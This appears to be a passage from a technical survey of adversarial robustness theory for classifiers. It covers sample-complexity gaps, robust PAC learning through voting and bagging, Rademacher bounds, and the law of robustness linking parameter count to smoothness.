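The unlabelled images provided more than 90% of the improvement that true labels would have given. Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled images from the web to the full CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy under attack reached 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without the extra images, and accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Self-training without the adversarial step resulted in zero accuracy under attack, so the extra images help only if the training also uses attacks.

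Unlabelled data is less efficient when some of it is irrelevant. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs comes from the two clouds and the rest is pure noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs. At α = 10%, it needs ten times as many relevant inputs and a hundred times as many inputs in total. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) studies unlabelled data from a different source, and extends the result on the gap between standard and robust learning to a wider family of Gaussian models.

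Self-training only needs inputs that resemble the real ones, so it could use images from a generative model instead of photographs. The lower bound still applies to a procedure that fits a generator to the n labelled examples and then trains on its output, because the bound covers every procedure that starts from those examples. In the cloud model, generated data can therefore reduce the number of labelled examples needed only if the generator was trained on additional data or has some information about θ built in. Measured gains from generated images may come from that additional data or information, or from using the original images better than ordinary adversarial training does.

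### Well-separated classes can cost more, or nothing extra

The Gaussian clouds overlap, so the best possible robust error is higher than the best possible standard error. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar generalised the model to every norm. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) point out that the gap in this generalisation comes from the difference between the two errors, and they study the case where both errors can be zero.

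Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes with every point at least ε away, and no flat boundary has a larger margin. Many flat boundaries may be accurate, but only this one is robust to perturbations of size ε. To find it, the learner needs examples very close to the edge of each class, and the number it needs grows with d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for some distributions of this kind, any algorithm for learning linear classifiers has an expected robust error of at least order d/n. The maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the training points, has a standard error of at most order 1/n on the same data. This gap of a factor of d is larger than in the cloud model, even though the classes here don't overlap.

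The result changes if some flat boundary withstands the budget ε and still leaves a further Euclidean margin γ. An adversarial version of the perceptron, a classic algorithm for linear classification, then achieves a robust error of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the Euclidean diameter of the data after expanding every point into the ball of its allowed perturbations. The algorithm attacks each training example in turn and, when the attack succeeds, adds the attacked input multiplied by its label to the weights. The dimension d does not appear explicitly in the bound, but under an ℓ∞ budget Δ is at least 2ε√d, so the bound is independent of d only if γ also grows like √d.

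It is unclear which case is closer to real images. Bhagoji and colleagues found the classes in their image samples far apart in ℓ∞, which suggests plenty of room between them, but a flat boundary cannot separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Both gaps depend on choosing data for which standard learning needs unusually few examples. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs only a constant factor more examples than standard learning.

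### More data can make a robust model worse on ordinary inputs

Adversarially trained models are often less accurate than standard ones on unperturbed inputs, and more data does not necessarily close that gap. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) shows this for the cloud model, with minus the score as the loss and every weight limited to a fixed range.

Standard training gives each coordinate the largest allowed weight, with the sign of that coordinate's average in the training data. Adversarial training does the same when the average's absolute value exceeds ε. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because the adversary could more than cancel the coordinate's contribution.

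If ε is larger than every coordinate of θ, extra data make it increasingly certain that all the weights will be zero, and the gap in loss keeps growing. If ε is smaller than every coordinate, the gap grows at first and eventually shrinks to zero. For example, with a single coordinate, θ = 1, s = 2, ε = 0.9 and weights between −1 and 1, the gap is 0.03 with one training example, peaks at 0.39 with about 24, and is still 0.06 with 1,000.

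*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) argues that more data can even raise the robust model's loss on unperturbed inputs. This follows from the zero-weight rule when ε is above the coordinates of θ. The paper also describes a middle range, with ε slightly below those coordinates, where the loss falls, rises and then falls again as data is added. This second claim looks doubtful, because the paper's definition of the robust classifier leads to the zero-weight rule, and under that rule the loss falls steadily whenever ε is below every coordinate of θ.

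Their second example counts mistakes instead of using a linear loss. The points come in pairs, one from each class, at a distance μ above and below a horizontal axis. Before training, the classifier's boundary is the axis, which makes no mistakes. If ε is greater than 2μ, protecting a training point from every allowed change pushes the boundary past the other point in its pair. Each new pair in the training set therefore adds a mistake.

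Neither paper contradicts the finding that more data lower the robust error, because both measure performance on unperturbed inputs. The lasting harm appears only when the perturbation budget is as large as the signal that distinguishes the classes.

### Functions of a few directions

The number of extra training examples needed for robustness can also be independent of the input dimension d. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, study predicting a number that depends on only k directions in the input, where k stays fixed as d grows. The adversary can change each input by at most a constant ℓ2 distance, and the loss is the squared error after the worst such change.

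They first show that the best robust predictor can ignore the irrelevant directions if these are statistically independent of the relevant ones. In that case, averaging any predictor f's output over the irrelevant directions doesn't increase the worst-case loss, because an adversary who moves only along the relevant directions causes f at least as much loss, on average, as any adversary can cause the averaged predictor.

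This suggests training a two-layer network in two stages. Standard training finds the relevant directions and fixes the first layer, and adversarial training then sets the second layer. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues assume that the first stage returns enough first-layer weights pointing along the relevant directions. Under this assumption, the number of examples the second stage needs depends on the budget, the desired accuracy and k, but not on d.

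The total number of examples still depends on d, because the oracle needs data. With Gaussian inputs and a polynomial target, known methods find a single direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and several directions from about d². Standard learning by the same methods needs these examples too, so robustness adds no requirement that grows with d. In simulations with d = 100, adversarial training reached a lower robust error when it started from a first layer already fitted by standard training than when it trained the whole network from scratch.

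The result requires both the ℓ2 budget and the independence assumption. If the inputs are correlated, the best robust predictor may use directions unrelated to the target. The ℓ∞ case remains open.

The size of the budget explains much of the contrast with the Gaussian clouds, where the allowed change can have a Euclidean length of ε√d. Under a constant ℓ2 budget of 1, an attack would raise the error of the classifier that learns from one example at d = 150,528 only from 1% to about 1.2%. If the ℓ2 budget is ε√d, robustness again requires on the order of ε²√d examples, because the averaging argument and the lower bound both still hold.

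## Can every learnable class of classifiers also be learned robustly?

When the data form Gaussian clouds, the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the shape of the clouds. An older question in learning theory is how many examples are enough to learn a good classifier from a given class, such as all linear classifiers, whatever distribution the data come from. For standard error, the answer depends on a number called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Two papers from 2026 prove that the answer for robust error is the same up to a constant factor, provided that the learner may combine several classifiers from the class.

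### What VC dimension measures

A class shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the classifiers on a line that assign 1 to every point above some threshold and 0 to all others have v = 1. They can give a single point either label, but none of them can assign 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher. Linear classifiers of d-dimensional inputs have v = d + 1.

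A small v limits overfitting. Suppose the true labels come from a threshold, and the learner picks any threshold that fits 1,000 examples. All its errors lie between the nearest examples on either side of the true threshold, and that gap contains at most 0.2% of the probability on average, whatever the distribution. In general, if some member of the class makes no errors, any member that fits all n examples has a standard error of at most order v/n, up to a logarithmic factor. If every member makes some errors, the learner can get its error within order √(v/n) of the best member's. If v is infinite, no such guarantee is possible.

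The natural way to learn robustly is to pick a classifier from the class that correctly labels every allowed perturbation of every training example. Adversarial training approximates this rule, which I'll call robust fitting.

### A class where no single member is a safe choice

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that robust fitting can fail even when v = 1. Their construction works as follows:

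1. Choose 3m inputs so far apart that their perturbation balls don't overlap.
2. For every way of choosing m of these inputs, create a classifier that labels everything 1 except for one point in each of the m chosen balls. These exceptions are never the original inputs, and no two classifiers share one.
3. No two points can receive all four possible labellings. If both are exceptions of the same classifier, every member gives them equal labels. Otherwise, no member labels both of them 0. So v is at most 1.
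4. Let the data source be uniform over 2m of the 3m inputs, all with the true label 1. One classifier has all its exceptions near the other m inputs, so its robust error is zero.
5. A learner that sees m examples has to pick a classifier with exceptions in m of the balls. At best, it can place them all near inputs it hasn't seen, but at least half of those belong to the source. Its robust error, averaged over the possible sources, is therefore at least ¼.

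Every member has zero standard error here, so standard learning needs no data. Montasser and colleagues combine such constructions for every m into one class with v = 1. A proper learner, meaning one whose output always belongs to the class, cannot learn this class robustly, however many examples it is given.

For any given m, an improper learner can easily solve the construction by taking a majority vote of three members. No two members share an exception, so at most one of the three is wrong at any point. The vote therefore labels every point 1, which no single member does.

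The exceptions are isolated points, so the class is rather artificial. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any realistic class of neural networks has a similar gap between proper and improper learning.

### The first bound for voting

The same paper proves that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with finite v, whatever perturbations the adversary may use. The learner robustly fits classifiers from the class to many subsets of the data, each with on the order of v examples. A boosting algorithm then chooses among these classifiers, giving more weight to perturbed inputs that earlier choices got wrong, until at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on every perturbation of every training example. A random selection of the chosen classifiers is enough to keep the majority vote correct.

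The number of voters needed depends on the dual VC dimension v*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible pattern of votes is produced by some input. About v·v* of the n training examples are enough to reconstruct the final vote, so the rest act almost like a test set. This gives a robust error of order v·v*/n, up to logarithmic factors.

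For linear classifiers, v* is of the same order as v, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. At v = 10 that is 2,047, so this bound could require thousands of times as many examples as standard learning. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on v could be made linear.

### Bagging makes the bound linear

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, answered yes with a much simpler algorithm. Bagging is an old method that trains the same kind of model on random resamples of the data and lets the resulting models vote. Each voter here comes from three steps:

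1. Pick a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Robustly fit a member of the class to this resample.

If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the majority vote with on the order of v* voters has robust error of order v/n with high probability.

To see why voting helps, suppose the adversary had to choose how to perturb each possible input before the learner drew its data. Robust learning would then be ordinary learning on the perturbed inputs. Each robustly fitted classifier in the vote is correct on all the perturbed training inputs, and perturbing inputs by a fixed rule cannot raise the VC dimension. Standard theory therefore implies that only a small share of the classifiers fitted to different samples are wrong at a typical perturbed input.

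This holds for every fixed rule, including the one that moves each input to the point where the most fitted members are wrong. So for most inputs, no single perturbation fools many members. Each member may still be fooled near every input, but by different perturbations, and a vote fails only if one perturbation fools at least half of the voters. Montasser bounds the average squared share of fooled members by order v/n, so the probability that this share reaches one half is at most four times that bound. The learner doesn't have fresh datasets, so it uses the resamples in their place.

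*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* reached the linear bound independently. Its learner fits a member to every subset of the data and takes a vote. The proof counts the examples that this vote would get wrong if they were left out of the training set:

1. Suppose there are q such examples out of n, and fix a perturbation that fools the vote for each. At least half of the subsets that omit the example give a member that is wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all subsets.
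2. By averaging, at least 1/16 of all subsets give a member that is wrong on q/5 or more of the q perturbations.
3. If q is at least v, the class can produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of errors on q points. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least a share 1/(16·(eq/v)^v) of all subsets.
4. A robustly fitted member is never wrong on an example in its own subset. All the subsets behind this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so.
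5. It follows that 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)^v, which is impossible once q exceeds 60v.

Since at most 60v of the n examples fail when left out, the expected robust error is at most about 60v/n. For v = 10, about 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%. The paper also bounds the error when no member of the class is perfectly robust. The learner's robust error then exceeds the best member's by at most order √(v/n), whereas Montasser's bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

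Some robust learners still need exponentially many fits. Montasser proves that for some classes, any learner that can access the class only through robust fitting needs at least v* fits. With fewer, its robust error can exceed 20% with probability at least ⅓, however much data it has. In standard learning, a vote of three fitted members is enough for the optimal rate.

### Why the linear bound is consistent with the Gaussian gap

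The linear bound compares standard and robust learning, each on its own worst-case distribution. There, both need on the order of d examples to reach a fixed error with linear classifiers, or roughly 3,000 for CIFAR-10 images before constants. On the Gaussian clouds, one example is enough for standard learning and about √d are enough for robust learning, so robust learning is harder there but still well below the worst case in the number of examples it needs.

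Bubeck and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that on the order of d examples are enough for the clouds, because the task amounts to choosing among about 2^d possible distributions and their general bound grows with the logarithm of that number. The result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues for separated data is consistent with this, since their lower bound on the robust error is no higher than the worst-case rate for standard learning.

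The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters p, so for an overparameterised network v/n is above 1 and the linear bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also relative to the best member of the class, so it is of little use if every member has a high robust error.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* builds on the voting result by proposing an experiment that combines networks adversarially trained on different subsets of the data. It leaves open whether this would narrow the gap between training and test robustness. It might not, because the theorem assumes exact robust fitting, and adversarial training can miss the worst perturbation.

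### Bounds based on weights and smoothness

For large networks, theorists often limit the size of the weights instead of counting parameters. Rademacher complexity measures how closely members of a class can match random ±1 labels on the training inputs, and it bounds the gap between training and test loss. The adversarial version applies the same measure to the worst loss within the perturbation budget.

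For networks with bounded weights, the standard Rademacher complexity depends only logarithmically on the dimension d. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) proved a lower bound on the adversarial complexity that contains a factor of √d, so high dimension appears to make robust generalization harder. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a suitable choice of norm avoids the dimension term for linear classifiers, but is not enough on its own to avoid it for neural networks.

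*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) then proved an upper bound for deep networks that has the same form as the best standard bound. Standard proofs approximate the class by a finite list of networks on fixed inputs. This doesn't work directly for robust learning because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change, so Xiao and colleagues built a list that stays accurate for all allowed perturbations at once.

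Their bound replaces the maximum length of an input with the maximum length of a perturbed input. This maximum grows by ε for ℓ2 perturbations and by up to ε√d for ℓ∞ perturbations, so the factor of √d that Yin and colleagues found remains. It matters less for images, because their length also grows like √d. A CIFAR-10 image with a typical pixel value of 0.5 has a length of about 28, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 adds at most 1.7, or 6%.

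That small increase can't account for the 50-point gap that Schmidt and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10. However, the comparison holds the size of the weights and the score margin fixed, and adversarial training may change both. These are also only upper bounds, so two similar bounds don't imply similar gaps in practice.

Another approach drops the fixed class altogether and assumes only that the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, determine how fast the best possible method learns in this setting under an ℓ2 budget of ε. They measure how far its robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error. With equal smoothness β in every direction, the excess in the worst case is of order

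n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(ε),

where a larger α means that fewer inputs have nearly even odds between the two labels. The first term is the usual rate for standard learning. The second doesn't depend on n and remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. It is proportional to ε when αβ > 1, and to ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), which shrinks more slowly, when αβ < 1.

Attacks therefore add a fixed term to the error but don't change the rate at which more data reduce it. That rate is very slow in high dimension. With α = β = 1 and d = 10, halving the first term takes 64 times as many examples. The method that achieves these rates also has to average over wider regions when ε is large, because a boundary that follows every detail of the data leaves more inputs close to it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the inputs have a density bounded above and below over the whole cube, an assumption that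 natural images almost certainly violate.

### When the data suffice but the computation doesn't

Even when few examples are enough, finding the robust classifier may take too long. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task in d dimensions that an efficient algorithm can learn in the standard sense and that can be learned robustly from a number of examples polynomial in d. But robust learning takes exponentially many queries for any statistical-query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent essentially does. The result needs no unproved hardness assumption, but it doesn't cover other kinds of algorithm. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removes that restriction by making the standard cryptographic assumption that there are generators whose output no efficient algorithm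 can tell from random bits. In the task it constructs, some classifier withstands perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves.

Both tasks use specially designed distributions, and robust learning can be much easier on simpler ones. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) study standard Gaussian inputs in dimension d and classifiers for which, for every r, at most a share Kr of inputs lie within ℓ2 distance r of the decision boundary. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose standard error is within a chosen margin e of the best in this class, and the share of inputs within r of its boundary is at most of order Kr. When Kr is at most of order e, the running time is about d^(K²/e²), up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches a statistical-query lower bound for learning the same class without requiring robustness,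 so robustness adds little to the computation. The algorithm is still far too slow to be practical, because the exponent is around 100 even for K = 1 and e = 0.1.

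## Why does fitting noisy data smoothly take so many parameters?

To fit n labels exactly, a model has to satisfy n equations, and about n parameters are usually enough for that. Yet the networks people use often have far more parameters than training examples. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness offers a partial explanation. For d-dimensional data, a model that fits noisy labels and also changes slowly between data points needs about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting alone. Unlike the theorems on sample complexity, which bound the number of examples a learner needs, this one bounds the size of the model for a given number of examples.

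### One neuron per data point

The law began as a conjecture about two-layer networks. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) considered networks with m neurons of the form f(x) = Σ aⱼψ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where ψ is a fixed activation such as ReLU. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so p is about md. The inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1, and the labels are independent coin flips between +1 and −1, so there is no pattern to learn.

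Earlier work had shown that about n/d neurons can fit such labels. These neurons have about n parameters in total, which matches the equation count. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that any two-layer network with m neurons that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant L of at least order √(n/m). For the smallest networks that fit, with m = n/d, this lower bound would be of order √d. Bringing L down to a constant would take about n neurons, one for each data point.

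A network with few neurons has to be steep because its output depends on the input only through m directions, one per neuron. Two random points on the sphere are about √2 apart, but the part of their difference that lies in m given directions is typically only √(2m/d) long. If the points have opposite labels, f has to change by 2 over that short distance, so its slope must reach about √(2d/m). Training can choose directions that suit the data, but once n ≥ d, the differences between points are spread too evenly for any m directions to capture much more of them. This proves a lower bound on the slope of order √(d/m), which matches the conjecture when n is close to d but is weaker than the conjecture when n is much larger.

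In the other direction, n neurons are enough for a smooth fit. The neuron 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) equals 1 at the data point xᵢ and 0 at every point of the sphere more than 0.45 away. In high dimension, the data points are far enough apart that the regions where the neurons are nonzero don't overlap. The sum of the neurons, each multiplied by its label, therefore fits every label with L at most 10.

Intermediate sizes are harder. When Bubeck and colleagues used each neuron to fit n/m points with the same label, they got an L of order (n/m)·log d, well above the conjectured √(n/m). They reached √(n/m) for networks close to the minimum size, but with a polynomial activation, an approximate fit and only certain values of n.

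They also trained ReLU networks on coin-flip labels and kept those that memorised the labels. They estimated L by the largest gradient at 1,000 fresh random inputs, and this estimate grew roughly in proportion to √(n/m). With n = 10,000 and d between 10 and 5,000, the estimate stayed about constant in networks with n neurons and grew like √d in networks with 10n/d neurons. This supports the predicted scaling, but only for the networks that one training method finds, and the estimate probably misses each network's steepest point.

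The conjecture is hard to prove because it allows weights of any size. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves it up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations.

### The universal law

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers almost any kind of model, including deep networks, in exchange for a limit on the size of the parameters. It makes four assumptions:

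- The n training pairs (x, y) are independent draws from one distribution, with labels between −1 and 1.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant c, so an L-Lipschitz function typically stays within about L√(c/d) of its mean. A mixture of such distributions is also allowed, with up to order n/log n components.
- The label noise σ², which is the average variance of y once x is known, is greater than zero.
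- Each function in the class is determined by p real numbers of at most polynomial size in n and d, and its output changes smoothly with those numbers.

Then, with high probability over the training data, every function f in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − η satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ order of (η/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The fitting margin η is the amount by which f beats the noise level on the training set. Because the bound holds for every f in the class at once, it doesn't matter how training chose f.

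Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a self-contained proof with explicit constants. Let W be the diameter of the set of allowed parameters, and J the largest ratio of a change in output to a change in the parameters. If nη² is at least 4,096·log(16/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the Lipschitz constant is at least

(η/512)·√(nd/(cQ)), where Q = p·log(48WJ/η) + log(16/δ).

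Q is the parameter count with the logarithmic factors written out. This version is slightly weaker than the informal one because it has η instead of η/σ, and σ is at most 1.

### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

Suppose each of the n labels is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin flip. If L is much smaller than √d, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most of the sphere, so it can match at most one of the two labels on most inputs. About half of the examples have the other label, and the function fits each of them only if the input falls in a rare region, which has probability about e^(−d/L²). A function chosen in advance therefore fits all n labels with probability about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A class needs roughly e^(nd/L²) different functions before one of them is likely to fit by chance, and p parameters provide only about e^p. So p must be at least about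 nd/L², or equivalently, L must be at least about √(nd/p).

The full proof has to handle partly predictable labels and inexact fits. Here g(x) is the average label at x, and z = y − g(x) is the noise. We can assume f stays between −1 and 1, since clipping it to that range doesn't increase its training error or Lipschitz constant.

1. **Beating the noise level means correlating with the noise.** For each example, (f − y)² = (f − g)² − 2z(f − g) + z². The first term on the right is never negative, and with high probability z² averages at least σ² − η/4 over the training set. If the training error is at most σ² − η, the average of z(f − g) must therefore be at least 3η/8.
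2. **The correlation must come from the variation in f.** The noise averages out against g, which is fixed, and against the mean of f, which is a constant. With high probability each of these contributes at most η/8. That leaves an average of at least η/8 for z multiplied by the deviation of f from its mean.
3. **For one smooth function, this is very unlikely.** By isoperimetry, f typically deviates from its mean by about L√(c/d). Multiplying by z gives a quantity with mean zero, and its average over n independent examples is typically of order L√(c/(nd)). The probability that this average reaches η/8 is at most about 2·exp(−η²nd/(10⁴cL²)).
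4. **A finite class gets one chance per function.** Let F be a finite class of functions with Lipschitz constants of at most L. The probability that any of them beats the noise level by η is at most 2·exp(log|F| − η²nd/(10⁴cL²)), plus a small term from the first two steps that doesn't grow with |F|. A fit is therefore unlikely until L reaches about (η/100)·√(nd/(c·log|F|)).
5. **A grid makes an infinite class finite.** Consider the parameter settings whose functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and choose a grid of them with spacing η/(16J). Moving to the nearest grid point changes f by at most η/16 anywhere and raises the training error by at most η/2, so it preserves half the margin. The grid has at most (48WJ/η)^p points, so log|F| is at most p·log(48WJ/η).

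The logarithm in the last step is modest. If W and J are both 10,000 and η is ½, it is about 23, which lowers the bound on L by a factor of 4.8. But the step needs bounded parameters, because a finite grid can't cover an unbounded set. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law.

The dimension d enters only in step 3. For a function with values between −1 and 1, however steep, Hoeffding's inequality already limits the probability of a strong correlation with the noise to order exp(−nη²), ignoring the constant in the exponent. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) explains that isoperimetry improves on this only when L is below √(d/c). Above that, f is steep enough to vary across its whole range on ordinary inputs, so the smoothness assumption doesn't improve the bound. For arbitrary bounded inputs without isoperimetry,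 *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* (2023) proves a bound of only √(n/p).

The law is most informative when p is between about n and nd. Peter proves that if Q is below nη²/1,024, probably no function in the class, smooth or not, beats the noise level by η. As p rises from about n to about nd, the bound falls from order √d to a constant. Beyond nd parameters, the bound is uninformative because any function that fits both labels must have some slope.

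### A construction that nearly matches the bound

A simple function shows that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit. It is a sum of cone-shaped bumps, one centred on each data point, with height equal to that point's label and a radius of half the distance between the two closest points. The bumps don't overlap, so their sum fits every label exactly. Its Lipschitz constant L is the slope of one bump, which is 2 divided by the smallest distance. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least about 1 apart unless there are extremely many of them, so L is at most about 2. Storing a centre and a label for every bump takes n(d + 1) numbers.

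A model can use fewer parameters if each bump depends on only the first k coordinates of the input. For random points on the sphere, this shrinks the typical distance between points by a factor of √(k/d), so the bumps have to be narrower and steeper by a factor of √(d/k). The function now has p = n(k + 1) parameters and an L of order √(d/k), which is about √(nd/p). This works as long as k is at least of order log n, which keeps any two points from ending up much closer together than is typical. Varying k from about log n to d therefore covers the whole tradeoff between p and L, up to constants and logarithms.

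This shows that the theorem can't be improved much for models in general, but not that every architecture can reach the bound. A particular type of network might not be able to fit the data smoothly with only nd parameters.

### An example with 10,000 points

For n = 10,000 random points on a sphere in d = 100 dimensions, with coin-flip labels that the model fits exactly, σ² = η = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law then gives L ≥ √(1,000,000/p).

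| Parameters p | Neurons in a two-layer network | Lower bound on L | Safe radius 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The model with 10,000 parameters has one for every label, which is enough to fit the labels if we only count equations and unknowns. For inputs of length 1, its Lipschitz constant L can guarantee stable labels only within about 0.1 of each training point. The model with a million parameters could guarantee a radius about ten times larger. Halving L takes four times as many parameters because the lower bound on L is inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count.

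The last row is too optimistic by about a factor of 2. At these values of n and d, the two closest points are typically about 1 apart. If they have opposite labels, no classifier can protect both against changes larger than ½. The bump construction reaches this limit with 1,010,000 parameters and an L of about 2.

The constants in Peter's theorem prevent it from applying at this scale, because for 95% confidence its condition on nη² needs about 23,600 examples. More data wouldn't help much, because where Q is large enough for Peter's result to leave room for a fit, the explicit bound on L is never above √(d/c)/16, or about 0.6 for d = 100 and c = 1, but any function that takes the values +1 and −1 on this sphere has an L of at least 1. The law is therefore best read as a statement about how L scales with n, d and p. The proof doesn't justify using it to calculate the size of a particular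 network, although Peter didn't try to optimise the constants and the true ones may be much better.

### Depth, shared weights and compressed networks

The law depends on how many parameters a network has, but not on how they are arranged, except that depth can affect J. A small change to a first-layer weight passes through every later layer, and each can amplify it, so J can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Q depends on J only through log J, so it grows at most in proportion to depth. Going from 5 layers to 50 with the same p weakens the bound on L by about a factor of 3. The bound therefore allows deep networks to fit noise somewhat more smoothly than shallow ones, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

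In a convolutional network, a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and the network may apply it at 50,176 positions in a 224 × 224 photograph. The filter still adds only 27 to p, because p is the number of values that training can set independently. Reusing the weights can raise J, but the bound again depends only on the logarithm of J. A convolutional network may therefore have far fewer parameters in the law's sense than a fully connected one that performs as many multiplications, and a correspondingly higher bound on L.

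Another way to try to avoid needing so many parameters is distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Suppose a network with a million parameters fits the 10,000 points smoothly, and a network with 10,000 parameters learns to copy it. Distillation may help the small network find the best function it can represent, but the law applies to every such function, including those that training on the noisy labels would never have found. If the copy still fits the noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order 10, so it can be smooth only if it gives up fitting the noise.

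Pruning is less clear-cut. It sets most of a network's weights to zero, often after training has shown which ones matter. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) point out that the choice of weights to keep can itself store information about the data. They prove a version of the law that replaces p with an effective parameter count. Up to logarithmic factors, this count is the number of remaining weights plus the mutual information between the data and the pattern of zeros (how much one reveals about the other).

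For example, pruning a network with a million weights to 5% leaves 50,000. The choice of which weights to keep can carry up to about 286,000 bits of information. If that choice ignores the data, it adds nothing to the effective parameter count, which stays at 50,000. If it depends heavily on the data, the effective count can be several times larger, which makes a smoother fit possible. The effective count never exceeds the original p, apart from logarithmic factors, so a pruned network can't fit more smoothly than the law allows for p parameters. Kumar and colleagues use this to explain why pruning before training usually works worse than pruning afterwards. They argue that patterns chosen after training carry much more information about the data, although their experiments could only approximate the amount.

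### Stopping at the noise level

The law does not constrain a model whose training error is at or above the noise level σ². With coin-flip labels, the function that is zero everywhere has a training error of 1, which equals σ². Its Lipschitz constant is 0, and it needs no parameters. In general, the average label g(x) has a training error close to σ², and it may be very smooth and easy to represent.

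Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1 and someone has flipped 10% of them at random. The average label is then 0.8 or −0.8, and σ² = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. A model that outputs these averages gets every true label right, agrees with 90% of the training labels and has an η of about zero. Fitting the flipped labels as well reduces the training error to zero, which raises η to 0.36, and by the law L must then be at least of order 0.6·√(nd/p). For a model with a training error of 0.18, the lower bound is half as large. Most of the increase in the bound in this example comes from memorising wrong labels, which a robust classifier doesn't need to do.

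Early stopping and penalties on large weights therefore avoid the law if they keep the model from fitting the noise. Kumar and colleagues think that networks commonly do fit below the noise level in practice. Image classifiers with nearly perfect test accuracy often have a lower loss on training images than on test images, and the researchers take this gap as a sign that the network has memorised some noise. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can have such a gap even when the labels contain no noise.

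Kumar and colleagues also suggest a broader reading of σ², as the part of the task that is hard for a given kind of model to learn. Clean labels can then act like noisy ones if the model has no general rule for predicting them and has to memorise them. They cite Feldman's argument that such memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy, because real datasets contain many rare kinds of example. If so, fitting the data only down to the noise level would lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs. The broader reading is plausible for photographs, but it goes beyond what the theorem proves, because the theorem defines σ² by the variation in labels that no model could predict from the input.

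### The law as a bound on generalization

No function can have an expected squared error below the noise level σ² on fresh data, because no function can predict the noise. A model whose training error is η below σ² therefore has a gap of at least η between training and test error. The law limits how large this gap can be for a smooth model. Up to constants and logarithms, the training error of a function with p parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most L can fall below σ² by at most about σL√(p/(nd)).

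Bubeck and Sellke turn this into a general bound through Rademacher complexity, which is low here because a smooth function on isoperimetric inputs varies too little to match random labels well. For functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the complexity is at most of order L√(p/(nd)) or 1/√n, whichever is larger. The older bound, which doesn't use smoothness, is √(p/n). With n = 10,000, d = 100 and p = 100,000, the older bound is 3.2, too large to be useful for labels of size 1. The new one is 0.32 at L = 1 and rises to 1 at L = 3.2, the smallest L at which the law allows this model to fit coin-flip labels exactly.

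This reading removes an apparent conflict with the warning in classical learning theory against having more parameters than examples. At a fixed L, adding parameters still weakens the guarantee. But a larger model can fit the same data with a smaller L, and the two effects can cancel. In the bump construction, L√(p/(nd)) is about the same for every k. The bound therefore allows a very large model to generalise if it is smooth enough, but it doesn't explain why training would produce a smooth function rather than one of the many steep ones that fit equally well.

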